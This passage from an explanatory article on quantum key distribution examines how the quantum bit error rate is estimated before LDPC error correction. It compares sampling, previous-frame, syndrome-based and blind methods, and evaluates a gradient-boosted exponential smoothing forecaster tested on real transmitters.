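| True QBER | Estimate | Disclosed per key bit | Theoretical minimum | Ratio | First attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.163 | 0.141 | 1.15 | should usually succeed |
| 2% | 3% | 0.224 | 0.141 | 1.58 | succeeds, with waste |
| 3% | 3% | 0.224 | 0.194 | 1.15 | should usually succeed |
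| 3% | 2% | 0.163 | 0.194 | 0.84 | should fail |

If the true QBER is 2% and the estimate is 3%, Alice discloses 6,081 bits per frame instead of 4,424. Bob's decoding is easy and probably quick, but the 1,656 unnecessary bits are public, so the final key shrinks by the same number.

If the true QBER is 3% and the estimate is 2%, Alice sends 4,424 bits when even a perfect decoder would need 5,287. Under the disclosure rule, she needs 12 extra rounds just to reach that minimum, and a real decoder needs more. Each round requires another exchange of messages and another run of the decoder, and the frame may reach its time limit before decoding succeeds.

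Mueller and colleagues fixed the true QBER at 2%, 4% and 6% and gave the correction software estimates that were too high or too low. With LDPC codes, underestimates harmed efficiency more than overestimates of the same size. Underestimates also increased the number of messages, whereas a single message was enough with overestimates. Part of the reason is probably that, once the punctured bits run out, Alice has to reveal key bits, most of which Bob already has.

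The result from Mueller and colleagues doesn't carry over exactly to the 2022 scheme. The version of blind reconciliation they tested starts with all the filler punctured, so a small mistake in the estimate matters only if it leads to a different stored code. Borisov and colleagues adjust the filler to the estimate, which brings the first disclosure closer to the target, but every small mistake in the estimate then changes that disclosure.

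A precise estimate matters most when the QBER is low, because the entropy curve is steepest there. Overestimating by one percentage point raises f_EC to 2.01 at a true QBER of 1%, to 1.58 at 2%, and to only 1.25 at 8%. Borisov and colleagues also concluded from their simulations that low error rates call for a more precise estimate, because codes with a rate of 0.75 or more, which are used at those error rates, gave less stable results.

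### From efficiency to key length

Borisov and colleagues estimate the average length of the secret key from one block as

final length ≈ L × (1 − FER) × {κ × [1 − h(E)] − f_EC × h(Q)}

This is an average version of the formula for QRate's privacy amplification, without the small fixed deductions. L is the length of the block, and E is again the upper limit on the error rate among the single-photon bits. The other terms are new:

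- 1 − FER is the share of frames that survive correction. A lost frame contributes nothing.
- κ takes the place of the count m. It is the lower limit on single-photon bits as a fraction of the verified key.
- f_EC × h(Q) is the leak per key bit, where Q is the QBER of the signal pulses.

The forecast affects only f_EC and FER. The other quantities depend on the light, the detectors and the decoy statistics.

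If no frame fails in a block with κ = 0.6, E = 3% and a true QBER of 2%, a correct estimate gives a final key of about 436,000 bits. An estimate of 3% for every frame gives about 353,000 bits, 19% fewer.

Losing one frame removes about 8,700 bits of final key, as much as overestimating the QBER by one percentage point in each of five frames. A scheme that aimed for an f_EC very close to 1 would save a little key on every frame but lose some frames completely. Borisov and colleagues say their main research objective is to balance low f_EC against low FER. A more accurate QBER estimate makes this easier, because Alice needs less margin to keep the same share of frames.

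The same increase in f_EC uses up more of the raw key when the QBER is higher. Mueller and colleagues calculate that raising f_EC from 1.0 to 1.4 uses up an additional 3% of the raw key at a QBER of 1%, but 16% at 8%. However, a one-point error in the QBER estimate changes f_EC most when the QBER is low.

The formula for key length leaves out time, but users care about secret bits per second. Borisov and colleagues calculate this rate by dividing the final key length by the time needed to produce and process the block. Extra rounds and long decoder runs lower the rate even when every frame is eventually corrected.

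## How was the error rate estimated before machine learning?

In their 2018 paper, Kiktenko and colleagues list four ways to estimate the error rate before correction. Alice and Bob can reveal some of the key, assume a typical value, reuse the rate of the previous block, or infer the rate from syndromes. Revealing bits uses up key. The other methods don't use up key directly, but their estimates can be inaccurate or come too late.

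### Revealing a random sample

In the textbook protocol, Alice and Bob publicly compare a random sample of their bits, then discard it. This method needs no assumptions about the link and estimates the error rate from the same frame that Bob is about to correct.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many bits the two parties reveal. A sample of n bits has a standard error of √(Q(1 − Q)/n), where Q is the QBER. At a QBER of 2%, 3,136 bits give a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, and 19,600 bits give 0.1. These samples would take up 12% and 72% of a 27,200-bit frame. *Multi-Matrix Post-Processing for Quantum Key Distribution* (Gao, Jiang and Lu, 2019) describes this trade-off between precision and key length as the drawback of sampling.

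Estimating the error rate from a sample of revealed bits is hardest for short keys. *Sampling Rate Optimization for LDPC-Based Information Reconciliation Protocol in QKD* (Morozov, Evsutin and Yarygin, 2025) recommends revealing at most 18%, 11%, 10% and 7% of keys of 264, 528, 792 and 1,056 bits, respectively, when using an LDPC code from the 5G mobile standard. That is roughly 50 to 80 bits. At a QBER of 2%, a sample of 74 bits contains one or two errors on average, and more than a fifth of such samples contain none.

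*Quantum Bit Error Rate Analysis in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) compares four ways of calculating how far the true QBER may be from the rate measured in a sample. Their results can differ widely. For a sample of 74 bits with no errors, the Wald formula gives a 95% interval of zero width, as if the QBER were certainly zero. The upper limit is 4.9% with the Clopper–Pearson method and 16% with Hoeffding's inequality.

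Sampling also takes an extra exchange of messages before correction can start. Nguyen and colleagues consider this inefficient when the average QBER is low.

### Assuming a typical value

The simplest method is to assume a fixed error rate typical of the equipment. According to Kiktenko and colleagues, this works only if the channel is very stable.

It also needs a separate value for each link. When Borisov and colleagues tested QRate devices, the average QBER was 1.2% with no channel loss and 2.4% with a loss of 20 decibels (dB), at which 1% of the light gets through. If Alice assumed 2% on both links and aimed for an f_EC of 1.15, the actual f_EC on the link without loss would be about 1.75, so she would disclose far too much information. On the 20 dB link it would be just under 1, and Bob's first attempt would fail.

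### Reusing the previous block

Once Bob has corrected a frame, he can count his errors exactly and use the result as the estimate for the next frame. This uses up no key. Mueller and colleagues used this method in their 27-hour test on an Italian commercial system, whose temperature control they had switched off to make the error rate vary. Even so, the estimate was within half a percentage point of the true QBER almost all the time. One frame needed many extra disclosed bits because the estimate was too low.

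The accuracy of the estimate depends on the length of the block. A short block contains few errors, so its QBER is partly a matter of chance. Chance affects a long block less, but the link may change while Bob is collecting it. Mueller and colleagues got the best estimates from medium-sized blocks, about as long as the 65,536-bit frames they used for correction. The system took about ten seconds to collect each frame.

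Processing two or four frames at once made the estimates worse, because the last finished frame was then further in the past. This is a drawback for fast systems, which often rely on parallel processing. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the method can also be inaccurate for satellite links, because the signal fades more severely than in fiber and the QBER varies a lot from block to block.

### Inferring the rate from syndromes

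Bob can learn something about the error rate from Alice's syndrome before he has located a single error. If a parity check covers d key bits, Alice's and Bob's results differ when an odd number of those bits are wrong. The probability of this is

p = [1 − (1 − 2Q)^d] / 2

Bob counts the share of checks that differ and solves the formula for Q:

Q = [1 − (1 − 2p)^(1/d)] / 2

For checks that cover 20 bits, about 28% of the results differ at a QBER of 2%, and about 35% at 3%. With longer checks, this share gets close to one half at any error rate, and the count becomes less informative. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use only the shortest checks in their code.

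An earlier version of this method required every check to cover the same number of bits. Kiktenko and colleagues extended it to irregular codes and to frames with filler. They ignore any check that covers a punctured bit, because its results differ half the time regardless of the QBER, and they leave shortened bits out of d. The estimate is the QBER that makes the observed differences most likely, after a correction that strongly discounts values outside 1% to 8%.

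Like sampling, estimating the error rate from the syndrome measures the current frame, but it discloses nothing extra because Alice has to send a syndrome anyway. However, she must choose a code before computing the syndrome, so the estimate comes too late to guide that choice. Bob can still use it to set the decoder's starting confidence values or to work out how much more information he needs.

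Nguyen and colleagues use it for the second purpose. Alice starts with a code rate of 0.9. If Bob can't decode the frame, he estimates the QBER from the syndrome and asks for a suitable code. If the estimate is 4%, he asks for the code with rate 0.6, and they skip the attempts at 0.8 and 0.7. Alice sends only the additional checks, because each code in the family contains all the checks of the higher-rate codes.

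Gao and colleagues compute several syndromes from the same key, using different parity-check tables. They construct the tables so that all the syndromes together leak no more information than one does. In their simulations, with error rates between 0.7% and 2.7%, this gave better estimates than either using a single syndrome or revealing half of the key.

### The 2018 test

Kiktenko and colleagues at the Russian Quantum Center near Moscow tested these ideas on sifted keys from an industrial QKD system. They estimated the QBER of each frame from the previous frame, from the syndromes, and from the simple average of the two. The table gives the root-mean-square error of each estimate in percentage points. This is a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses.

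| Frame length | Previous frame | Syndromes | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 bits | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 bits | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 40,000 bits | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Estimates from syndromes were less accurate than estimates from the previous frame for short frames, but more accurate for long ones, which contain more checks. The previous-frame estimate stopped improving once frames reached 20,000 bits. If the QBER had stayed at 3%, chance alone would have made successive frames differ by about 0.39 percentage points at the shortest length and 0.12 at the longest, 40,000 bits. The previous-frame estimate was off by 0.26 points at that length, so most of its error probably came from real changes in the link.

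The average was most accurate at every frame length because the errors of the two estimates were uncorrelated and partly canceled. For the longest frames, the predicted error is √(0.26² + 0.17²)/2, or 0.155 points, very close to the measured value. The syndrome estimates were also too high on average, by 0.20 points for the shortest frames and 0.08 for the longest. Kiktenko and colleagues suggest subtracting a constant to correct this, and giving more weight to the more accurate estimate.

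These differences matter because, at a QBER of 2%, an overestimate of 0.26 points increases the first disclosure by about 10%, and an overestimate of 0.15 points increases it by about 6%. But the test was small, with a few million bits of key and only one or two hundred of the longest frames. The average also can't guide the first choice of code, because half of it comes from a syndrome, which can't be computed until a code is chosen. In the test, the team chose that code using the previous frame's QBER.

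### Starting without an estimate

Martinez-Mateo, Elkouss and Martin (2012), in *Blind Reconciliation*, proposed to skip the estimate. One of their examples uses a code with a rate of 0.5 and 2,000 positions, of which 1,800 hold key bits and 200 hold filler. With three attempts, it works like this:

1. Alice punctures all the filler and sends her syndrome of 1,000 bits. Because of the puncturing, this discloses only 800 bits of information about the key.
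2. Bob tries to decode. If he fails, Alice reveals 100 of the punctured bits, which brings the disclosure to 900.
3. Bob tries again. If he fails, she reveals the last 100.
4. If the third attempt fails too, they give up on the frame.

Alice could also reveal one bit at a time, which discloses the least but may take 200 steps. Martinez-Mateo and colleagues found that three attempts are nearly as efficient.

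However, the scheme can only adjust the disclosure between 800 and 1,000 bits, the theoretical minimums for QBERs of about 9.2% and 13%. At a QBER of 2%, Alice's first message would disclose 3.1 times the minimum. At a QBER well above 13%, all three attempts would fail. Alice and Bob therefore need a rough idea of the error rate to choose the code. Martinez-Mateo and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that no estimate is needed "except for the one implicitly embodied in the selection of the code".

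### The MISIS estimator of 2022

Borisov and colleagues estimate the QBER from earlier frames and use decoy pulses to check for sudden changes. Their basic estimate is an exponential moving average (EMA), a running average that gives recent frames more weight. It starts with the QBER of the frame six places back and then takes in the next five frames, one at a time:

new EMA = 0.33 × QBER of the frame + 0.67 × old EMA

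The latest frame has a weight of 33%, and the four before it have 22%, 15%, 10% and 7%. The oldest frame has 14%, because the average starts from it. Borisov and colleagues chose 0.33 by experiment.

Averaging reduces the effect of chance. At a steady QBER of 2%, the measured rate of a 27,200-bit frame typically varies by 0.085 percentage points. An estimate from the previous frame alone would be off by about 0.12 points, and the EMA by about 0.09. No forecast based on earlier frames could typically be off by less than 0.085 points, because the next frame has its own random variation.

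However, the EMA reacts slowly. The table below shows what happens if the QBER jumps from 2% to 5% and stays there, assuming Bob eventually corrects every frame.

| Frame after the jump | EMA estimate | First disclosure divided by the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.04 |
| 6 | 4.6% | 1.08 |
| 7 | 5.0% | 1.15 |

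For the first four frames, Alice's first message contains less than the theoretical minimum, so Bob will normally need extra rounds.

The decoy check is meant to catch such jumps. Bob knows the decoys' error rate in each frame before he corrects that frame. He calculates the mean and standard deviation of the weak-decoy error rates over the 50 frames of a block. If a frame's rate is at least three standard deviations from the mean, he treats it as a burst of errors and uses that frame's decoy rate instead of the EMA.

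The decoy error rate is a cautious substitute for the signal error rate because it tends to be higher. Weak decoy pulses cause fewer clicks, so background clicks make up a larger share of them. For a 20 dB link with the pulse settings of Borisov and colleagues, a misalignment error of 2% and one background click per million pulses, the QBER formula gives 2.1% for signal pulses and 2.4% for weak decoys.

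There are too few decoy bits for an estimate based on them to replace the EMA all the time. With the same settings, a frame of 27,200 signal bits comes with only about 4,000 weak-decoy bits, and random variation shifts their error rate by about 0.24 percentage points. The check will therefore usually miss a jump of less than about 0.7 percentage points. It can also miss a long jump, because one that affects more than about five of the 50 frames increases the standard deviation so much that none of them is three standard deviations from the mean. The scheme uses the decoys only during detected bursts, whereas the later machine learning model uses them for every forecast.

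The last part of the estimator handles frames that Bob can't correct. He never learns their true QBER, so the scheme enters a penalty of 50% into the average. After one failure at a steady 2%, the next three estimates are 17.8%, 12.6% and 9.1%. For all three, the scheme picks the code with the lowest rate, and Alice discloses 16,000 bits per frame instead of 4,424. Bob should then have no trouble decoding, but with the example values from the previous section (κ = 0.6 and E = 3%), each of these frames shortens the final key. The penalty is therefore practical only if failures are rare.

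### Results on QRate devices

Borisov and colleagues tested the whole scheme on data from QRate devices, with channel losses of up to 20 dB, equivalent to 100 km of fiber. Fewer than one frame in a thousand failed, and each point in the results covers 45,000 frames.

The team compared the scheme with two blind schemes. In one, Alice reveals another 480 bits in each extra round, while in the other she reveals 480 in the first extra round, 960 in the second, and so on. The new scheme produced about 20% more secret key than the blind scheme with fixed steps and about 40% more than the one with growing steps. It also processed about twice as many bits per second. The blind schemes' failure rate reached 10% at 20 dB.

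The step sizes explain part of the difference. At 20 dB, the average QBER was 2.4%, so the theoretical minimum disclosure was about 4,440 bits per frame. In both blind schemes, Alice starts by disclosing 1,600 bits. With fixed steps, she needs six extra rounds to reach the minimum. With growing steps, she reaches 4,480 bits after three rounds, which is too close to the minimum for reliable decoding. In the fourth and last round, she reaches 6,400 bits, 44% above the minimum.

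The estimator was one of several changes behind the 20% and 40% gains. The new scheme also had more code rates to choose from, followed a different rule in the extra rounds, and could reveal key bits after the punctured bits ran out. Borisov and colleagues did not test the scheme without the estimator, so the estimator's share of the gain is unknown. They also added the same estimator to a symmetric scheme, in which Alice decodes too, and got almost the same amount of key.

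Their evidence for the estimator itself is a graph of about 600 frames, in which the estimate closely follows the true QBER even during the burst from 2% to 8%. They give no average forecasting error to compare with the 2018 results.

### More than one error rate per frame

Morozov, Elezov and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Error Correction Procedures to the Time-Bin Quantum Key Distribution Protocol*, measured a separate error rate for each combination of bit value and detector, which gives a more detailed estimate than a single number. Their system at HSE University encodes bits in the arrival time of photons and has two detectors at the end of about 200 km of fiber. They sent only zeros for about 24 hours, then only ones for about as long.

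| Bit sent | Error rate at detector 1 | Error rate at detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.35% | 2.23% |
| 1 | 0.93% | 0.91% |

The bit value mattered much more than the detector. Morozov and colleagues think that imperfectly shaped pulses from the transmitter could explain this.

Since zeros turn into ones more often than the reverse, Bob should trust a received 1 less than a received 0. At detector 1, the decoder's starting confidence becomes 3.74 for a 1 and 4.65 for a 0, compared with 4.12 for both if the average error rate were used.

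In simulations with a 528-bit code, using the separate rates reduced the share of failed frames by a factor of up to 2.7 at low error rates. This is a large effect for extra detail that lowers the theoretical minimum disclosure by only about 2%. However, the team took only the error rates from real equipment. It simulated the decoding, using frames about 50 times shorter than QRate's.

Alice and Bob also have to keep the four rates up to date. Morozov and colleagues say that if Alice and Bob do this by sampling, they must reveal four times as many bits. Morozov and colleagues leave using syndromes to update the rates to future work.

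On satellite links, Bob may be able to estimate error rates in more detail without revealing any key. *Optimization of Information Reconciliation for Decoy-State Quantum Key Distribution* suggests measuring an ordinary beacon beam that travels the same path as the quantum signal. When less of the beacon's light arrives, the quantum signal is weaker too and its error rate is higher. Alice and Bob can then group bits with similar error probabilities and correct each group separately, which leaves them with a longer key.

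## How does the machine learning model predict the error rate?

Nigmatullin and colleagues treat the QBER as a time series, a sequence of measurements in order of time, and forecast its next value. Each record in the series contains six numbers: an error rate and a detection probability for the signal pulses, the weak decoys and the vacuum decoys. The detection probability is the share of Alice's pulses that Bob registers. If y_t is the record at time t, the model's input is

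x_t = (y_t, y_{t−1}, …, y_{t−d})

which is the latest record and the d records before it. The output is

forecast = expected value of the signal QBER at time t + 1, given x_t

The slides do not define the time step. It is probably one frame, because the student project behind this work aimed to forecast the current frame's QBER, according to MIEM HSE.

An expected value is an average over the possible outcomes. If records like the current ones were followed by a QBER of 2% half the time and 4% the other half, the ideal forecast would be 3%, which has the smallest average squared error. It may not be the best forecast for choosing a code, because squared error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, while Mueller and colleagues found that underestimates did more harm with LDPC codes.

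The QBER can be forecast because its values are strongly autocorrelated, meaning that each value tends to resemble the ones just before it. The team's existing method, exponential smoothing, relies on this. But according to Nigmatullin and colleagues, it has a high mean squared error in non-stationary stretches, where the level or variability of the QBER is changing.

### What decoy pulses can reveal

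Signal and decoy pulses travel through the same fiber to the same detectors. In the model of Ma and colleagues, the same three quantities therefore determine the error rates and detection probabilities at every intensity: the probability of a background click, the fraction of light that registers, and the misalignment error. A fault that changes one of these quantities affects the six numbers differently from a fault that changes another.

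The table below applies their formulas to a link with a loss of 20 dB, using settings listed by Borisov and colleagues. Signal pulses average 0.30 photons, weak decoy pulses 0.09 and vacuum decoy pulses 0.003. The detector efficiency is 13%, the misalignment error is 2%, and there is one background click per million pulses.

| Condition of the link | Signal QBER | Weak-decoy QBER | Vacuum-decoy QBER | Clicks per million signal pulses | Clicks per million vacuum pulses |
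|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.1% | 2.4% | 11.8% | 391 | 4.9 |
| Misalignment error rises to 5% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 391 | 4.9 |
| Background rises tenfold | 3.2% | 5.8% | 36.5% | 400 | 13.9 |
| Half of the light is lost | 2.2% | 2.8% | 18.3% | 196 | 2.9 |

Misalignment and stray light raise the weak-decoy QBER to similar levels here, but the signal QBER is 5.1% with misalignment and 3.2% with stray light. The 2022 estimator, which substitutes the weak-decoy rate for the signal rate during a burst, would be nearly right for misalignment. For stray light it would give 5.8% instead of 3.2%, and f_EC would be about 1.8. The two cases can be distinguished by their vacuum decoys, so a model that uses all six numbers could in principle avoid this mistake.

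But the vacuum decoys are a very noisy measure. With these settings, a frame of 27,200 signal bits comes with only about 170 vacuum-decoy bits, and chance alone moves their error rate by about 2.5 percentage points. A tenfold rise in the background would be obvious within one frame, but not a rise of a few percent.

Which decoy records the model uses also matters, and the public documents differ on this. In the slides' formula, every input comes from time t or earlier, so the latest signal QBER is already among the inputs. It measures any jump more precisely than the decoys from the same record because it is based on more bits. Decoys can still help identify the cause of the jump, but they can't warn of one that begins in the next frame.

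They could give that warning if the model also used the decoy error rates of the frame awaiting correction, which Bob has before he starts correcting it. In the code repository, rmnigm describes a model that does this. It forecasts the signal QBER from the signal QBER's past values, the current values of the additional series and earlier values of the others. rmnigm mentions seven variables but defines only six.

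NUST MISIS describes the decoys as a way to detect sudden changes in the channel or the detectors, which matches the repository better than it matches the formula in the slides. The journal abstract does not resolve this discrepancy. The team may have changed the inputs between versions, or the formula may be a simplification for a short talk.

Current decoy data would be especially useful after a frame fails. The 2022 scheme replaces the frame's missing QBER with a 50% penalty, but the frame's decoy error rates and detection probabilities are still available. Nigmatullin and colleagues do not explain how their model handles missing QBER values.

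### The candidate models

The team compared seven basic kinds of model, along with a combination of two of them.

- Exponential smoothing, the team's existing running average, can also be written as a correction: the new forecast is the old one plus a fixed share of its miss. In an example from Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, the forecast was 128, the actual value was 133 and the factor is 0.3, so the next forecast is 129.5.
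- ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) combines past values with past forecasting errors, often after replacing each value with its change since the previous one. Simple exponential smoothing is a special case, and OriginLab's *Algorithm for Single Exponential Smoothing* uses this connection to find the best smoothing factor by fitting an ARIMA model to the data.
- Kernel regression bases its forecast on past situations that resemble the present one and gives closer matches more weight.
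- A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results to the next layer.
- An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes the records in order and carries forward an internal memory, which it partly overwrites at each step.
- A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, processes the whole window of records together and calculates how much weight each record should have in interpreting the others.
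- Gradient boosting adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

*Boosted Embeddings for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) recommends CatBoost, one of several software libraries for gradient boosting. Two popular alternatives, XGBoost and LightGBM, are prone to overfitting, meaning they fit accidents of the training data that won't recur. CatBoost reduces this problem with "ordered boosting", which calculates the error for each training record using a model that was not trained on that record. Ecosyste.ms lists CatBoost among the packages for the QBER repository, but the slides do not name the library used to produce the results.

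### Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing

Nigmatullin and colleagues give the formula for the combined model as

ŷ = f_AR(x) + α f_GB(x)

where ŷ is the forecast, f_AR(x) is the forecast from smoothing and f_GB(x) is the correction from gradient boosting. AR presumably stands for "autoregressive", a term for models that forecast a series from its own past. Training chooses the trees so as to minimize

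Σ [y_i − f_AR(x_i) − f_GB(x_i)]²

over the training records, where y_i is the true QBER. The part y_i − f_AR(x_i) is the amount by which smoothing missed, so the trees learn to forecast the misses of smoothing rather than the QBER itself.

The slides do not define α in this formula. Elsewhere they use the same letter for the smoothing factor of 0.33, but here it multiplies the output of the trees. It probably controls how much of the correction the model applies, from none at α = 0, which would leave plain smoothing, to all of it at α = 1.

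A decision tree of this kind is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a number, usually the average miss of the training records that ended up there. In the invented example below, the QBER jumps at frame 4. The trees can use the QBER of the previous frame and, as in rmnigm's description, the weak-decoy QBER of the current one. Misses are in percentage points.

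| Frame | Previous frame's QBER | Current weak-decoy QBER | Smoothing forecast | True QBER | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.9% | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% | +0.1 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.5% | +1.5 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 3.4% | +0.9 |
| 6 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 3.4% | +0.6 |

1. Training searches for the question that best separates large misses from small ones. Here it is whether the weak-decoy QBER is above 3%. For frames 1 to 3 the answer is no, and their average miss is zero, so their leaf gets the value 0.
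2. For frames 4 to 6, a further question helps: was the previous frame's QBER above 3%? For frame 4 it was not, because the jump had only just begun, and this leaf gets +1.5. For frames 5 and 6 it was, and smoothing had partly caught up, so their leaf gets the average of their misses, +0.75.
3. The model adds only part of each value, say half, so that no single tree has too much influence. The forecast for frame 4 rises from 2.0% to 2.75%, which leaves a miss of 0.75 points.
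4. The next tree fits the remaining misses. If it uses the same questions, its leaves get 0, +0.75 and +0.375. Adding half of these values brings the forecast for frame 4 to about 3.1%. More trees would close most of the remaining gap.

The two trees can now correct a new forecast. Suppose smoothing predicts a QBER of 2.2% for a frame. The frame's weak-decoy QBER is 3.6%, and the previous frame's QBER was 2.1%. The trees add 0.75 and 0.375 percentage points, which raises the forecast to 3.3%.

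In this example, the correction would be the same if the weak-decoy QBER were 8% instead of 3.6%, because the answers to both questions would not change. A real model has many more leaves, but each still holds a constant based on past misses, so jumps much larger than any in the training data will tend to produce forecasts that are too low.

Plain gradient boosting has the same limitation, but for the whole QBER rather than just the correction, so its forecasts stay roughly within the range of error rates in the training data. Forecasters often deal with this by first transforming the series, for example into changes from one value to the next. The combined model can follow a slow rise to a new level without this step because the smoothing follows the rise. This may be what Nigmatullin and colleagues mean when they list "does not require additional transformations" among the model's advantages.

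Combining a simple forecast with a more flexible model of its errors is an established idea. *Explainable boosted linear regression for time series forecasting* (2020) describes earlier work that used an ARIMA model for the linear part of a series and a neural network for the nonlinear part. *A decision integration strategy for short-term demand forecasting and ordering* (2020) forecasts a hospital's need for red blood cells in much the same way as the QBER model. It estimates the trend and seasonal pattern, then uses boosted trees and clinical data to forecast the remainder, and adds the results. The QBER model uses telemetry instead of clinical data.

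### Results on recorded data

Nigmatullin and colleagues report four measures of forecasting accuracy on test data:

| Model | R² | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.42868 | 0.00543 | 0.00336 | 0.13154 |
| ARIMA | 0.55983 | 0.00477 | 0.00279 | 0.10892 |
| Kernel regression | 0.58688 | 0.00462 | 0.00268 | 0.10332 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.58804 | 0.00461 | 0.00267 | 0.10085 |
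| LSTM | 0.61842 | 0.00452 | 0.00277 | 0.10817 |
| Transformer | 0.38473 | 0.00520 | 0.00303 | 0.11804 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.62576 | 0.00435 | 0.00252 | 0.09703 |
| Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing | 0.62838 | 0.00434 | 0.00245 | 0.09463 |

MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average size of the difference between the predicted and true QBER. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, gives more weight to large differences. Both are fractions, so 0.00543 means 0.543 percentage points of QBER. MAPE, the mean absolute percentage error, divides each difference by the true value before averaging, so 0.13154 means about 13%. R² compares the model with a constant forecast equal to the average QBER. A perfect model scores 1, and the constant forecast scores 0.

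Gradient-boosted exponential smoothing performed best on all four measures. Its RMSE was 20% lower than that of exponential smoothing, and its MAE was 27% lower. At a true QBER of 2.5%, an overestimate equal to exponential smoothing's MAE would increase Alice's first disclosure by about 10%, compared with about 8% for the new model's MAE. RMSE fell less than MAE, which suggests that the new model improved ordinary forecasts more than it improved the worst ones, although the original problem was bad forecasts during unstable periods.

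ARIMA alone, without trees, reduced the RMSE by 12%, about 60% of the total reduction. Standard ARIMA uses only the past values of the series it forecasts, so if the team used that form, this part of the gain did not depend on the decoys either. Some of this gain may simply come from fitting the model to the data, since the smoothing factor of 0.33 dates from the 2022 scheme. Nigmatullin and colleagues give no result for smoothing with a newly fitted factor.

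Plain gradient boosting did almost as well as the combined model, with an RMSE of 0.00435 against 0.00434. The combined model's lead in MAE was slightly larger, at about 3%. The slides include no margins of error, so differences this small may be due to chance. Using boosted trees instead of another method seems to matter much more than whether the trees start from exponential smoothing.

The LSTM was also close to the best model by some measures, with an RMSE 4% higher and an R² only 0.01 lower. But its MAE was 13% higher than the best model's, and slightly worse than that of the much simpler multilayer perceptron.

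The transformer's results are puzzling. Its R² is lower than that of exponential smoothing, which makes it the worst model, but its RMSE is also lower, which makes it better than smoothing. This can't happen on a single set of test records, because

R² = 1 − RMSE² / variance of the QBER

and the variance would be the same for every model. The slides do not explain the contradiction. Solving the formula for the variance, and taking the square root, gives a standard deviation of 0.72 percentage points for each of the first four models in the table, 0.73 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the two boosted models and 0.66 for the transformer. Rounding is too small to account for these differences.

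The models were therefore probably not all scored on the same records, or the team averaged results from several data sets. A model that needs a longer history may have had to skip the first records of each series, and the slide's heading refers to "test datasets" in the plural. The comparison with exponential smoothing hardly changes, because R² implies a 19% reduction in RMSE instead of 20%. But the LSTM's disadvantage in RMSE shrinks from 4% to a little over 1%, and the transformer's ranking is unclear.

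All eight models still made fairly large errors. If the records came from frames of 27,200 bits with a QBER of about 2.5%, chance alone would cause an RMSE of about 0.09 percentage points, while the best model's RMSE was 0.43. In that case, most of its error probably came from real changes in the link that it did not predict, some of which may be impossible to predict from telemetry.

The slides describe f_EC as the main measure for comparing algorithms, but the table of offline results does not include it. The team measured f_EC only in its later tests on real transmitters.

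### "Lightweight" and "interpretable"

Only the English version of the journal abstract by Nigmatullin and colleagues describes their preferred models as interpretable. The Russian version mentions just the models' low computing requirements.

A model is lightweight if it needs little computation. A trained tree makes a prediction by just comparing a few numbers with thresholds and reading off the value of a leaf. A hypothetical but plausible model with 1,000 trees of six comparisons each would need 6,000 comparisons and 1,000 additions per forecast, while the LDPC decoder updates confidence values for 32,000 positions in every round. The forecast would add very little to Bob's work, and he could make it without a graphics processor.

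This does not show that neural networks would be too slow. A small multilayer perceptron also needs little computing compared with the decoder, and Nigmatullin and colleagues publish no running times for the models. In the slides, the stronger argument for trees is that they were at least as accurate as the networks.

A model is interpretable if a person can understand why it gave a particular forecast. *Explainable boosted linear regression for time series forecasting* notes that decision trees and combinations of them are popular in forecasting partly because they are interpretable. An engineer can read a single small tree like the one in the example, but not the sum of hundreds. The combined model is still somewhat interpretable, because it shows how much of a forecast comes from smoothing and how much from the trees. Standard tools can also rank the inputs by their influence on the forecast.

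The team has not published such a ranking, and the slides don't compare the model with and without decoy data. It is therefore unknown how much the decoy data improves the predictions, even though NUST MISIS presents it as an important feature of the algorithm. A ranking would also show whether the trees rely on the vacuum decoys, which are informative about stray light but very noisy.

Nigmatullin and colleagues also leave out many details that another team would need to repeat the work. They do not disclose the amount of data, the number of devices or links, the window length d, the number and depth of the trees, or the value of α. They do not say whether the test records came from a later period than the training records. In a series with strong autocorrelation, mixing training and test records at random gives most test records close neighbors in the training data, which makes the results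 look better than they would in use. Some of these details may be in rmnigm's research code, but its description doesn't identify the version or settings used to produce the published table.

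## Did the predictions improve error correction on real equipment?

Nigmatullin and colleagues tested their forecasts twice on real transmitters, each time against the exponential moving average (EMA) that the system already used. The machine learning model reduced the information Alice disclosed by about 1.4% in the first test and made no measurable difference in the second.

| | First test | Second test |
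|---|---|---|
| Model | gradient-boosted exponential smoothing | gradient boosting |
| Training | on the whole dataset | repeated during operation |
| f_EC with the model | 1.349 | 1.229 |
| f_EC with the EMA | 1.368 | 1.230 |
| Reduction in disclosure | 1.4% | about 0.1% |
| p-value | about 0.000001 | about 0.257 |

A lower f_EC means Alice disclosed less. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. In that case, a difference as large as the first would almost never occur, but one as large as the second would occur about a quarter of the time.

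For the first test, the team chose the model that had done best on recorded data.

The second test was a response to a weakness that Nigmatullin and colleagues report in the model. Its forecasts became less precise in conditions unlike those in its training data, which came mostly from stable periods. Such data contain few drifts and jumps, when the EMA does badly and a better forecast would help most.

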